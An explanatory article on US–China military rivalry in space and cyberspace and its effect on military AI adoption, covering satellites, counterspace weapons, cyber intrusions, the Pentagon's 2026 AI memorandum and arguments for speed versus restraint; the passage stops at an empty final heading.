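# United States–China military competition in space and cyberspace and its effect on the race for military AI

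## Satellites, computer networks and AI in the American and Chinese militaries

The United States and China compete for military advantage in space and in cyberspace, the world's linked computer networks. Each country directs its forces through satellites and networks that the other can attack, and each is adding artificial intelligence (AI) to those systems.

Taiwan, which China claims, is the most likely place for the United States and China to fight. China expects to be able to win a war over the island by the end of 2027, according to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*. American forces would have to cross the Pacific to take part. Over such distances they would rely largely on satellites to find targets, navigate and communicate, and Chinese forces would need satellites to find them. Analysts disagree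 about whether this rivalry pushes both militaries to use AI before they can trust it, and about whether the two countries could restrain each other.

### What satellites do for a military

Militaries use satellites for four main purposes. Communication satellites carry orders and data between units too far apart for ordinary radio. Navigation satellites broadcast timing signals that receivers use to calculate their position. The American system is GPS and the Chinese one is BeiDou, and both guide missiles as well as cars. Reconnaissance satellites photograph the ground, map it by radar through cloud and darkness, or pick up radio emissions. Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch. The United States has operated missile-warning satellites since the 1970s. Albon (2026) reported in October, in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, that the last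 two of the old type had retired ahead of a new system.

The U.S. Army War College's *2024 Annual Estimate of the Strategic Security Environment* (2024) also lists nuclear command and control among the functions that satellites make possible. Some satellites therefore serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces, an overlap that specialists call *entanglement*. As a result, Washington could mistake an attack meant only to slow a fleet in the Pacific for an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

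The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in *The Final Frontier* (2025) that without satellites, American forces might be unable to see the whole battlefield, guide munitions, get warning of missiles or command units around the world. China has also become more vulnerable to losing its satellites because, as the Commission notes, its forces come to depend on each one it adds for spotting and striking ships at long range.

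A satellite's height largely determines what it can do. Cook (2026), in *How China's space weapons could threaten America*, puts low Earth orbit at roughly 100 to 1,200 miles (160 to 1,900 kilometres) up. A satellite there moves at about 17,500 miles an hour and circles the planet in about 90 minutes. It sees fine detail and its signals arrive quickly, but it drops below the horizon within minutes, so constant coverage requires many satellites. Geostationary orbit lies about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles once per rotation of the Earth, so it stays over one spot and can watch a third of the globe continuously, which suits missile warning, weather and telecommunications. It tends to be large, expensive and hard to replace. Most navigation satellites fly between the two, in medium Earth orbit.

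Satellites no longer have to give up as much detail to watch an area constantly. In December 2023 China launched Yaogan-41, a camera satellite in geostationary orbit. The Commission thinks the satellite can probably follow car-sized objects across the Pacific and Indian oceans without interruption.

### How many satellites each side has

More than 16,000 active satellites are in low Earth orbit, and Cook reports that the American company SpaceX operates over two-thirds of them. Most of SpaceX's satellites belong to Starlink, its civilian internet network; Starshield is the military version. The Straits Times' *US, China arm for space warfare* (2026), a Reuters investigation, puts the number of Starlink satellites at about 11,000.

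China had 1,506 payloads in orbit at the end of June 2026, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). The Commission had counted about 1,060 satellites in December 2024. If both counts used the same method, China's fleet grew by about 40 percent in eighteen months. China is also building two satellite constellations to compete with Starlink, and had launched 368 satellites for them by June. But its launches are behind schedule, with 37 in the first half of 2026 against a target of 140 for the year.

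More than 510 of China's satellites can do reconnaissance. That figure dates from November 2025 or earlier, and China launched 67 such satellites in 2024 alone, so the current number is probably higher. In October 2026, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, judged that the reconnaissance satellites in low orbit can photograph any place on Earth within 30 minutes. *DIA's Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026) relays the agency's judgement on behalf of DeepSat, a company developing its own reconnaissance satellites.

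Total satellite counts overstate American military strength in space, since most Starlink satellites carry internet traffic. Kong (2026) reports in *China leads in GPS-style, reconnaissance and anti-satellite abilities* that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, concluded in June 2026 that China had moved ahead in satellite navigation, reconnaissance and anti-satellite weapons. The conclusion about weapons is the least reliable of the three, because both governments keep most of that work secret.

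### Ways of attacking a satellite

A *counterspace weapon* is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying a satellite, its radio links or its ground stations. An *anti-satellite (ASAT) weapon* is a counterspace weapon that attacks the satellite itself. The Secure World Foundation, a research group that tracks counterspace weapons in 13 countries, sorts them into five kinds in its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*.

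- Missiles fired from the ground. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites this way in 2007 and later turned the technology into a working weapon against low orbits. A Chinese launch in 2013 peaked at 30,000 kilometres, so higher orbits may be within reach too. The United States shot down a satellite of its own in 2008.
- Manoeuvring satellites, which approach another satellite and could then jam, seize or ram it. In 2022 China's SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way. That was useful housekeeping, and the same machine could tow away a live one.
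- Lasers and other beams, which can dazzle a camera or, with more power, ruin it. China has several on the ground, and the U.S. Space Force expects that by the late 2020s it could have some strong enough to damage a satellite's structure.
- Jammers, which drown a satellite's signal in noise. A related trick, spoofing, feeds the receiver a false signal. Chinese forces regularly practise with jammers in exercises.
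- Cyberattacks on the computers that run a satellite or the equipment that uses it. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite network of the American company Viasat.

The United States, Russia and China have the largest counterspace arsenals, according to the Foundation's researchers cited in Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). The United States and China both now have weapons in orbit.

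The risk of war depends more on whether an attack on a satellite does lasting damage than on which device causes it. A jammed satellite works again once the jamming stops, but a shattered one becomes thousands of fragments that can hit any spacecraft, including the attacker's. Anti-satellite tests by four countries have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, and the Foundation finds that 2,773 of them are still in orbit. Countries have so far used only non-destructive attacks on satellites in war.

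### Espionage, prepositioning and attack

Hostile activity in computer networks takes three forms, which news reports often confuse. *Cyber espionage* steals information without disrupting the network. In 2024, for example, a Chinese cybersecurity firm broke into several American telephone companies in a campaign that investigators named Salt Typhoon. *Prepositioning* means gaining hidden access to a rival's networks in peacetime so as to be able to disrupt them in a war. The Department of War classifies Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation inside American infrastructure, as prepositioning. A *cyberattack* disrupts the network, as in the Viasat case. The Department of War believes that China could at least interrupt something like a natural gas pipeline for days to weeks.

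Defenders who find an intruder in a network find it hard to tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to prepare an attack. The Department of War acknowledges that access gained for spying can later be used for an attack. Defenders therefore have to infer the intruder's purpose from the target. A defence ministry's email is worth reading for intelligence, but an intruder who stays quietly in a pipeline's control system for months is probably waiting to attack, because the system holds few secrets.

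Nearly all the public detail is about Chinese intrusions, because American agencies publish what they find and say little about their own operations. It is therefore no basis for judging which country carries out more intrusions.

### Who is in charge

President Trump established the U.S. Space Force in 2019 to train and equip units for space. U.S. Space Command directs those units in operations, and U.S. Cyber Command directs operations in computer networks.

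China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body. In December 2015 Beijing put space, cyber and electronic warfare under a single Strategic Support Force. It dissolved that force in April 2024, and three organisations now report to the Commission directly:

| Organisation | Main work |
|---|---|
| Aerospace Force | Launches, satellite operations, reconnaissance and communication from space |
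| Cyberspace Force | Cyber and electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, psychological and influence operations |
| Information Support Force | The PLA's own networks and communications |

Only the Information Support Force was new; the other two had existed inside the old structure. Together with a logistics force, the three make up the "four arms" that stand beside China's four services (army, navy, air force and rocket force), according to *PLA's New-Quality Forces*, by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a U.S. Air Force research centre. The institute writes elsewhere that Chinese commentators see the Aerospace Force as the information backbone for precision strikes and early warning.

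According to the Department of War, the reform was meant to improve network warfare. *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), a study by India's Takshashila Institution, stresses that it gathers China's offensive cyber and electronic specialists in one place. The Cyberspace Force handles both reconnaissance and warfare, which makes it no easier for outsiders to tell Chinese espionage from sabotage.

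### Where AI comes in

Five kinds of work in space and cyberspace suit AI, meaning here software that has learned from data to recognise, predict or plan.

The most obvious use of AI with satellites is sorting imagery. Hundreds of reconnaissance satellites produce more pictures than analysts can look at. A program trained on labelled examples can go through them all, flag the few that appear to show an aircraft carrier, and pass those to an analyst. China is already fielding automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit, according to the Department of War. Speed is another reason to automate. A state-owned Chinese company plans to have 300 satellites in very low orbit by 2030 that are supposed to deliver a requested picture within 10 to 15 minutes, and a human analyst could easily spend that long on one image.

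The US Defense Intelligence Agency counts more than 35,000 objects in orbit that are 10 centimetres or larger. Software can predict their paths, warn of collisions and detect when a satellite departs from its usual behaviour, which may be the only early sign of an attack.

The evidence for military use of AI is weakest in planning operations. A planner can run a simulated battle many times with different choices and compare the results, and AI can propose the choices or play the enemy. The Department of War says the PLA is "almost certainly working to" add AI to its wargames. This is an intelligence judgement about what the PLA is trying to do, and it does not show whether Chinese commanders have anything they would rely on.

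AI can search software for flaws that would let an outsider into a computer network. Whoever finds a flaw can repair or exploit it, so the same tool helps both attackers and defenders. AI can also guard a network by learning its normal traffic, flagging unusual activity and disconnecting a suspect machine faster than a technician could.

The consequences of an error vary widely across these five. When software mistakes a cargo ship for a destroyer, an analyst who checks the picture loses only a few minutes. But if software cuts off part of a military network on its own during a crisis, commanders may think the enemy did it.

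### Terms that the argument turns on

An *arms race* is an unusually fast military build-up by rivals, each reacting to the other. Altman (2026) reports in *China's Growing Armada Of Spy Satellites* that a senior Space Force general argued in February 2026 that the United States must be able to attack threats in orbit as well as protect its own satellites, partly because China's spy satellites are multiplying. Growth alone would not make this an arms race, because China would be launching many of its satellites for commercial reasons anyway. Calling it one requires proof that the two countries are reacting to each other.

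A *security dilemma* arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and arm in turn. China's satellite navigation system, BeiDou, is an example. According to a retired Chinese general, the PLA lost track of some of its missiles during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 after an alleged disruption of GPS. *Strategic Vulnerabilities in Space* (Khalid, 2025) traces China's decision to build BeiDou to that humiliation. The motive was defensive, but the network helps Chinese missiles find American ships. Each government tends to see only the other's part in this cycle. In *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, a Chinese military commentator called the DIA's October 2026 assessment of Chinese space weapons a case of a thief crying "stop thief".

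*Deterrence* means persuading a rival not to attack, usually by threatening to retaliate. Khalid explains that the rival must believe the threatening state both can and would do serious harm. In September 2025 an American satellite closed in on a British one while a suspected Chinese spy satellite passed about 83 kilometres below. A retired British air force officer told Reuters that the approach was "almost certainly a strategic signal to China" to leave the British satellite alone. Neither government has confirmed this, and a signal may not deter very well if it takes experts to interpret it.

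The *offence–defence balance* compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend, and it can differ between satellites. A missile that destroys one of America's few advanced spy satellites does great harm, but using it on one Starlink satellite achieves almost nothing because thousands remain. Large constellations therefore favour the defender until somebody finds a cheap way to disable many satellites at once. *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* (Werner, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a Space Force intelligence official pointed to a Chinese paper on a powerful ground-based microwave weapon for use against satellites. Such research is far from a working weapon, but it shows the kind of method an attacker would look for.

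A *first-strike incentive* is what a state gains by attacking first instead of waiting to be attacked. Texts by PLA-affiliated authors recommend cyber operations early in a conflict to cripple the enemy's command and reconnaissance systems. A commander who expects to lose these systems at the start of a war has a reason to attack the other side's first. These texts are not war plans, however, and the strength of the incentive is disputed.

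### Three positions

Advocates of fielding military AI quickly argue that the slower country will see less, react later and risk *strategic surprise*, an attack or new capability that it did not expect or prepare for and that changes its strategic position. Critics reply that racing leads both militaries to trust unproven software with satellites, warning systems and networks, which makes a war by mistake more likely. Advocates of *mutual restraint* want both countries to pledge not to attack first, with the pledges backed by the threat of retaliation and by regular contact, because they believe neither country could fight or live normally without these systems.

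## The case for deploying military AI quickly

Advocates of fast deployment argue that China is already putting AI into its forces, and that when two forces with AI fight, the one that sees and acts first has the upper hand. They add that both countries rely on satellites and networks that they could lose in the first hours of a war, so a country that starts behind will have no time to catch up. They conclude that falling behind in AI invites an attack that a lead would deter.

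In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By September he was warning that if China pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter and even the huge American defence budget could not protect the country. 凤凰网's *美财长贝森特：中国AI一旦领先美军费再多也没用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, cites Bloomberg's report of that speech. Bessent was talking about AI in general, but the Pentagon applies the same reasoning to weapons, intelligence and office work.

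### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War issued orders based on this argument in a memorandum to senior officers and officials, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The Secretary writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and wants an "AI-first" force.

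The Secretary writes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gives no estimate of either risk. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. The Secretary's judgment covers everything the Pentagon does with AI, although imperfect alignment is much more dangerous in a targeting system, where it can kill the wrong people, than in an office assistant.

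The memorandum launches seven projects. Several of them use AI agents, programs that carry out a task of many steps with little supervision.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations of war against enemies that use AI |
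| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence by "dynamic pressure" in place of fixed postures |
| GenAI.mil | Three million civilian and military staff get the leading American AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | A standard method for building AI agents for office work |

Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month to two of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Each project's intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months. None of the seven projects is explicitly about space or cyberspace, although the one-line description of Project Grant is too vague to show what it involves. The Secretary also told every combatant command, including U.S. Space Command and U.S. Cyber Command, to choose at least three further projects within 30 days.

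Other instructions address delays within the Pentagon. It should have the newest commercial models running within 30 days of their public release, and its buyers must treat a supplier's ability to meet that deadline as a primary criterion. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed.

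A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The Secretary's list of "blockers" includes contracting and hiring rules, which few people would defend, but it also includes testing, evaluation and certification. How much testing the board could waive depends on how much the law requires and how much is only Pentagon policy.

The Secretary also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. AI companies usually publish rules about what customers may do with their models, and the Secretary has expressed concern that such rules might limit lawful operations. Under the new term, a company could not hold the military to a rule that forbids something the law allows, which leaves the law, and the Pentagon's reading of it, as the main limit on use.

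These are targets and deadlines, and setting them is no proof that the Pentagon has met them.

### Is China already adopting military AI?

The PLA calls fighting with AI *intelligentized warfare*. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a new phase of modernisation that brings AI, robots, autonomous vehicles and other new technologies to the battlefield. It follows "informatized" warfare, which centres on information and the networks that carry it. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, notes that China's 2019 defence white paper placed intelligent warfare "on the horizon". The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defence University, went further, and Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, interprets it as a change in doctrine, with victory now depending on people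 and machines together making better decisions than the enemy.

PLA writers picture a modern military as a "system of systems", with sensors, command posts and weapons joined by networks. They would rather paralyse this system than destroy it piece by piece, which would take a long time. They want AI to help find and strike the parts that hold it together while their own forces adapt faster than the enemy's. Satellites and computer networks are the obvious first targets. Some PLA-affiliated authors favour early cyber operations to win information dominance, so that their side knows what is happening and the enemy does not.

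The Chinese case for speed also resembles the American one in citing what the rival is doing as a reason to move faster. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* describes an April 2026 commentary in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. The commentary presented the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as the first in which AI was used at every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence and picking targets to planning and judging the results. The commentator concluded that the PLA must adopt AI faster to gain the advantage in future wars.

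So the first premise is true of China's intentions, and China is already fielding AI that detects and tracks targets from satellites. It is much less clear what the PLA could do with AI in a war. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) finds a gap between what the PLA has shown in experiments and what its writers expect. Those writers often treat AI as a shortcut for an army that lacks combat experience, which can hide weaknesses in training, campaign planning and joint operations. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* also found gaps in joint operations in 2025.

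The PLA has also lost senior commanders, and new software will not quickly make up for the damage to its leadership. In January 2026 Beijing removed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) predicts that these removals and the continuing purges will have an immense effect on the experience and ability of the PLA's future leaders.

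Evidence on which country leads in the underlying technology is mixed. Phoenix claims that China's open models, which anyone can download, match mainstream American ones at a fraction of the cost. But in January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, acknowledged that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much computing power. The Secretary of War speaks of building on an American lead. A country that is ahead has some time for testing, unless its better models don't reach its forces, which is the danger the memorandum warns of.

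### Seeing and acting first

Both militaries prize speed because a moving target soon leaves the place where it was seen. Suppose a satellite photographs an aircraft carrier travelling at 30 knots, or 56 kilometres an hour. If a missile crew receives the position half an hour later, the ship could be anywhere within 28 kilometres of it, an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only about 270 square kilometres, a ninth as large, because it grows with the square of the delay. Software that recognises the ship in seconds can therefore make an image useful for targeting when it would otherwise be out of date.

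Planners call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. The side that completes these steps first can fire first, and may destroy launchers or radars that the other side has not yet used. Agent Network is supposed to help with the whole chain.

But AI shortens only some of the steps in a strike. A satellite still has to come over the horizon, a missile has to fly to its target, and a senior commander may have to approve the shot. If a crew spends twenty of thirty minutes waiting for permission, faster image recognition can save at most the other ten.

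Not all PLA writers think that speed is the way to win, either. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a March 2026 PLA Daily article that proposes winning with very large swarms of drones. The article relies on Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because extra units both inflict more losses and spread the enemy's fire more thinly. By this law, 500 drones are an even match for 1,000 only if each is four times as effective as an enemy drone.

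The model assumes that every unit can find and shoot at every other, which is seldom true in real battles. The swarm also needs AI to coordinate it. Still, a country with better software but half the drones could lose this fight, so adopting AI first would not guarantee victory.

### Could satellites and networks fail in the first hours?

*Strategic Substitution* (Fiona Cunningham, 2022) explains why China has spent a quarter of a century preparing to attack American satellites and networks.

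Countries with nuclear weapons want to use military force to pressure one another without starting a nuclear war. The United States has relied on conventional forces strong enough to win outright, while Russia and Pakistan threaten to use nuclear weapons first. Neither approach suited China in the 1990s. Its conventional forces were too weak and would take decades to catch up, and its leaders doubted that the United States, which could retaliate in kind, would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons first.

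China found a third way, which Cunningham calls *strategic substitution*. It threatens to use cyberattacks, counterspace weapons and accurate conventional missiles to escalate a war, and keeps its nuclear weapons for retaliation. The United States would then have to accept the damage or use nuclear weapons first.

Two crises drove China's choice of weapons, as Cunningham recounts in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a talk on the book of that name. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 convinced Chinese leaders that the United States would probably intervene in a war over the island, and in December 1995 they decided to build up conventional missiles. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but many Chinese leaders still believe it was deliberate. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, told the PLA to find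 new sources of pressure urgently, and one of its top generals described the task as learning to "win from a position of inferiority". The PLA chose cyber and counterspace weapons because they were quick to develop and threats to use them were believable.

Such attacks could push a conventional war towards a nuclear one in several ways, Cunningham told The Wire China. They might disrupt a whole society by shutting down essential services. They might break an unspoken limit, such as the one against fighting in space, and raise the question of which limit will be broken next. They might also hit systems that serve nuclear forces as well as conventional ones, a problem known as entanglement.

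This history supports the premise that American satellites and networks would be targets, but it gives less support to the idea that they would all be lost in the opening hours. Cunningham distinguishes two ways of using space and cyber weapons. With *brinkmanship*, a country escalates so fast that both sides risk losing control. With *calibrated escalation*, it starts low, signals that worse will follow and keeps every step under central command. China's cyber forces began with something like brinkmanship, because junior operators had considerable freedom. Between 2012 and 2014 China tightened its control over them, because its own economy had come to depend on computer networks and it feared retaliation. In space, China always planned calibrated escalation.

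Under this plan, China might begin by jamming a few satellites as a warning. The plan also calls for leaders in Beijing to authorise each step, which fits poorly with the race for split-second decisions that advocates of fast deployment expect. But Cunningham is describing how China means to use these weapons for coercion. PLA planners also have ordinary military uses in mind, and a commander trying to sink a fleet has little reason to begin with a limited attack.

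In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a review of the book, the researcher Elsa Kania (2025) doubts that China could keep such control. China may fail to convey what an attack is meant to signal, and an intruder discovered in a sensitive network during a crisis looks like an attacker whatever the intention. Kania also notes that China's rapid nuclear build-up appears to contradict the claim that other weapons are substituting for nuclear ones. Cunningham answers that the build-up reflects a change in who shapes nuclear policy in Beijing, and that there is little evidence of China moving towards nuclear first use.

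Cyber and anti-satellite attacks now also look less decisive. In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham reports that China has studied the disappointing results of Russian cyberattacks in Ukraine to learn whether cyber weapons are useful for coercion. The American move to large constellations of cheaper satellites will make China's anti-satellite weapons less effective. Yet China has not given up on such attacks. To Cunningham, the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure look like the PLA putting its long-standing cyber doctrine into practice.

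Advocates of fast deployment conclude that AI must be in place before a war begins and must keep working when links fail. The Secretary therefore wants computing power "from datacenters to the edge", where the edge means ships, aircraft and field units. This makes sense for software that runs on board a drone, but large AI models usually run in data centres, and users reach them over networks. A military that comes to rely on these models therefore has one more reason to fear losing its connections.

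Cunningham does not count AI among China's substitutes for nuclear threats, because it is a general-purpose technology. But if AI gave China a large advantage on the conventional battlefield, Beijing might stop relying on coercion and plan to win outright. An American lag could therefore change what China is willing to attempt, which is a better argument for speed than any in the memorandum. However, nobody has shown that China is close to such an advantage.

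### Does a lead deter an attack?

On 20 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that Chinese AI models are "dangerous", that people are using them in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent saw no conflict between this competition and the understanding Trump and Xi had just reached on keeping humans in military decisions.

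The argument works best for software flaws. If American companies have the more capable model, they can find a flaw in American software before a Chinese model does, and repair it. A lead of a few months helps only if the repair takes less time than that. A large software company can often repair a flaw that quickly, but a water utility with control equipment that nobody has updated for years probably cannot, and an attacker with the second-best model could still find the flaw. Bessent gave no example of an attack in the remarks AsiaOne published, so it is hard to tell how much the Chinese models contributed.

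A country can also keep its lead by slowing its rival down. Four days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind". If so, China is less likely to pull ahead soon than his September warning implied.

Some history supports the wider claim that a lead prevents war. In 1996 the United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan, China had no good answer, and there was no war. American superiority may well have deterred an attack at the time, but it also gave China a reason to find out where American forces were most vulnerable and provoked the long search for weapons that Cunningham describes. By 2007 China had shown that it could destroy a satellite.

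Rong and Hu teach at China's National Defence University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article for PLA Daily, they warn of a further danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with humans. They expect AGI to make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. Striking first would then become the best form of defence, making war more likely. They urge the PLA to guard against a surprise strike by an enemy with AGI.

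Rong and Hu thus agree with the American advocates that whoever moves first in AI gains an advantage, but they conclude that a lead may frighten the weaker side into attacking while it still can. Their article is about a technology more advanced than anything the PLA had in January 2025, and PLA writers have since turned mostly to practical questions such as procurement. The article is evidence of what some senior Chinese thinkers fear, but it does not describe Chinese policy.

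### Does faster adoption make a military stronger?

Even if China is adopting AI and speed wins battles, the memorandum also depends on the assumption that the military that adopts AI faster becomes the stronger one. Its main measures are how quickly AI reaches the forces and how much they use it, but staff officers could consult GenAI.mil every day and still plan a bad campaign. The Secretary also wants to measure AI's effect on missions, which is the right thing to measure, but a military at peace has few ways to do so.

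China's experience with cyber weapons is a warning against expecting too much of military AI. Around 2000, PLA writers "breathlessly", in Cunningham's word, described what such weapons could do to an advanced country, and China adopted them partly because they were quick to acquire. Twenty-five years later, Chinese experts were asking why cyberattacks had not been decisive in Ukraine. People usually think a new weapon will be different, and Rong and Hu think this about AGI, though they concede that many countries' early hopes for cyberwarfare now look somewhat exaggerated.

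Advocates reply that adopting AI early helps a military learn faster. The Secretary calls adoption rates and cycle time, the time from one version to the next, "decisive variables", and wants projects in which failure "accelerates learning and improvement". Soldiers try a system, report its faults within days, and get a better version before the enemy has adapted to the old one. A force that repeats this cycle every month has twelve chances a year to correct its mistakes, while one that waits for a finished product may get a single chance. The Secretary adds that the United States has two decades of data from real operations that no other military can copy.

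This is a good reply for tasks in which mistakes are frequent, minor and easy to see. If software confuses a tanker with a warship, an analyst corrects it and the next version improves. Missile-warning software can't improve this way, because real attacks almost never happen and one false alarm could be catastrophic. Simulations such as those planned for Ender's Foundry could provide some of the missing experience, but they can only be as good as their designers' guesses about how China would fight. The operational data have a similar weakness, since much of the record comes from wars against opponents who could not attack satellites.

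## The case that haste makes both sides less safe

Critics of fast deployment mostly accept that AI can make a force stronger. They object that the United States and China each treat the other's progress as a reason to cut short their own preparation. Washington fields a system early because Beijing might, Beijing notices and does the same, and both end up relying on software they haven't tested properly. Neither gains much advantage over the other, and a war could start even if neither wanted one.

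This is the security dilemma applied to AI. An ISSF roundtable of scholars traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. The dilemma is most dangerous when technology seems to favour the attacker, as many Europeans believed in 1914. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an added difficulty with AI, which is harder to count than planes and missiles and can be tested only imprecisely. A government can photograph its rival's missile silos but has to guess what its rival's software can do, and military planners tend to overestimate. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about a race to AI far more capable than people, which they doubt China is set on yet, but software that identifies ships is just as hard to count.

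It is also hard to know when an AI system is ready. Engineers who have tested a missile at two temperatures can usually infer how it will behave between them. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), explains that machine learning lacks the theory to justify such inferences. A program that recognises destroyers in sunlight and in rain might still fail in evening glare. Machine-learning systems also keep changing, so testing has to continue after they enter service. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) conclude in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that current safety methods cannot guarantee that the most advanced models will be reliable in military use, and that research on the dangers lags behind adoption.

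### The cybersecurity dilemma

Breaking into another country's computer networks is the clearest example of a precaution that looks like a threat. Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that two countries that mean each other no harm but distrust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

One reason to break into a network is prepositioning, which means gaining access in advance to prepare for a later attack. A precise cyberattack takes long preparation because the attacker usually has to study the target network from inside and build a tool for it, and cannot easily reuse that tool against another target.

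Governments also break into foreign computers to defend themselves. As Buchanan recounts, documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, got into the computers Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. It learned who the operators' past victims were, who they planned to target next and what tools they used.

That was useful for American defence, but in an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what China would have thought if it had discovered the operation. Chinese officials would have found Americans inside the computers of China's own cyber force, and could not have told whether they were gathering warning of attacks or preparing to disable the force. A defensive intrusion gives at least as much access as hackers needed to wipe computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony.

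Officials who find an intruder are likely to judge the intrusion by how much they trust the other country, how important the network is and how dangerous they think intrusions are in general. Trust between Washington and Beijing is low. A government that assumes the worst might escalate, or strike before the attack it expects.

The sceptic Joshua Rovner points out that after attacks such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, most people went on shopping and sharing photographs online. He also favours a sharp distinction between offence and defence. A reply on War on the Rocks objects that shopping habits reveal little about what governments fear, and that the distinction does not hold in the most capable states' operations.

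Still, Rovner's doubts have some support in the record. Governments have discovered many intrusions, including China's Volt Typhoon operation in American infrastructure, and no known war has begun because a government misread one. Discoveries have usually led to more suspicion and more hacking. A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test, because officials would have hours rather than months to work out what an intruder was doing, and they would be tempted to let software respond for them. Schneider (2016) warned in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* that defences that automatically hack back could become "virtual tripwires".

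### The capability/vulnerability paradox

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, focuses mainly on how digital networks affect ordinary forces. These networks help a military fight better but also give its enemy something new to attack, which Schneider calls the capability/vulnerability paradox.

The SA-3 is an old Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile with an advertised 50 percent chance of destroying its target. A digital upgrade raises the advertised chance to between 72 and 99 percent, lets the radar receive targets from headquarters, and reduces the training the crew needs. But the connection to headquarters also gives an attacker a way into the system, and a crew that has only ever used the automatic display may not notice when it shows false information. In 2007 Israeli aircraft flew into Syria without any response from its fairly capable air defences,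 and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut them down.

Schneider distinguishes forces by how much they rely on digital technology. A *digitally independent* force hardly uses it. A *digitally enabled* force fights better with it but can fight without it. A *digitally dependent* force has given up the old methods and cannot fight properly once its networks fail.

Forces that depend on networks are the most capable, but Schneider also expects them to be the most likely to enter a war unintentionally. A weaker enemy's best hope is to disable the networks at the start. The dependent side knows this, so it has a reason to destroy the enemy's weapons first, even though it would win a longer fight. Schneider compares this dependence with the need for oil. Engines made armed forces more powerful but also dependent on fuel, and the American oil embargo was a major factor in Japan's decision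 to attack Pearl Harbor.

In 2016 Schneider thought that few, if any, states were completely dependent, but that the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way. In a later study, Schneider concluded that greater centralisation and reliance on data could make the problem worse. AI brings both. An article on War on the Rocks describes large data hubs as tempting targets for a first strike, and adds that an enemy could corrupt the data or attack the algorithms that analyse them.

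A force can adopt AI without becoming dependent on it if it keeps a way to do the same job without AI. Schneider therefore recommends equipment with manual modes, training without data links, and campaign plans that do not rely on digital systems. These precautions cost money and take time away from practice with the newest tools, so a military in a hurry is likely to skip them. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum may discourage them, since it puts funding under review for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

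### A game of deploying and waiting

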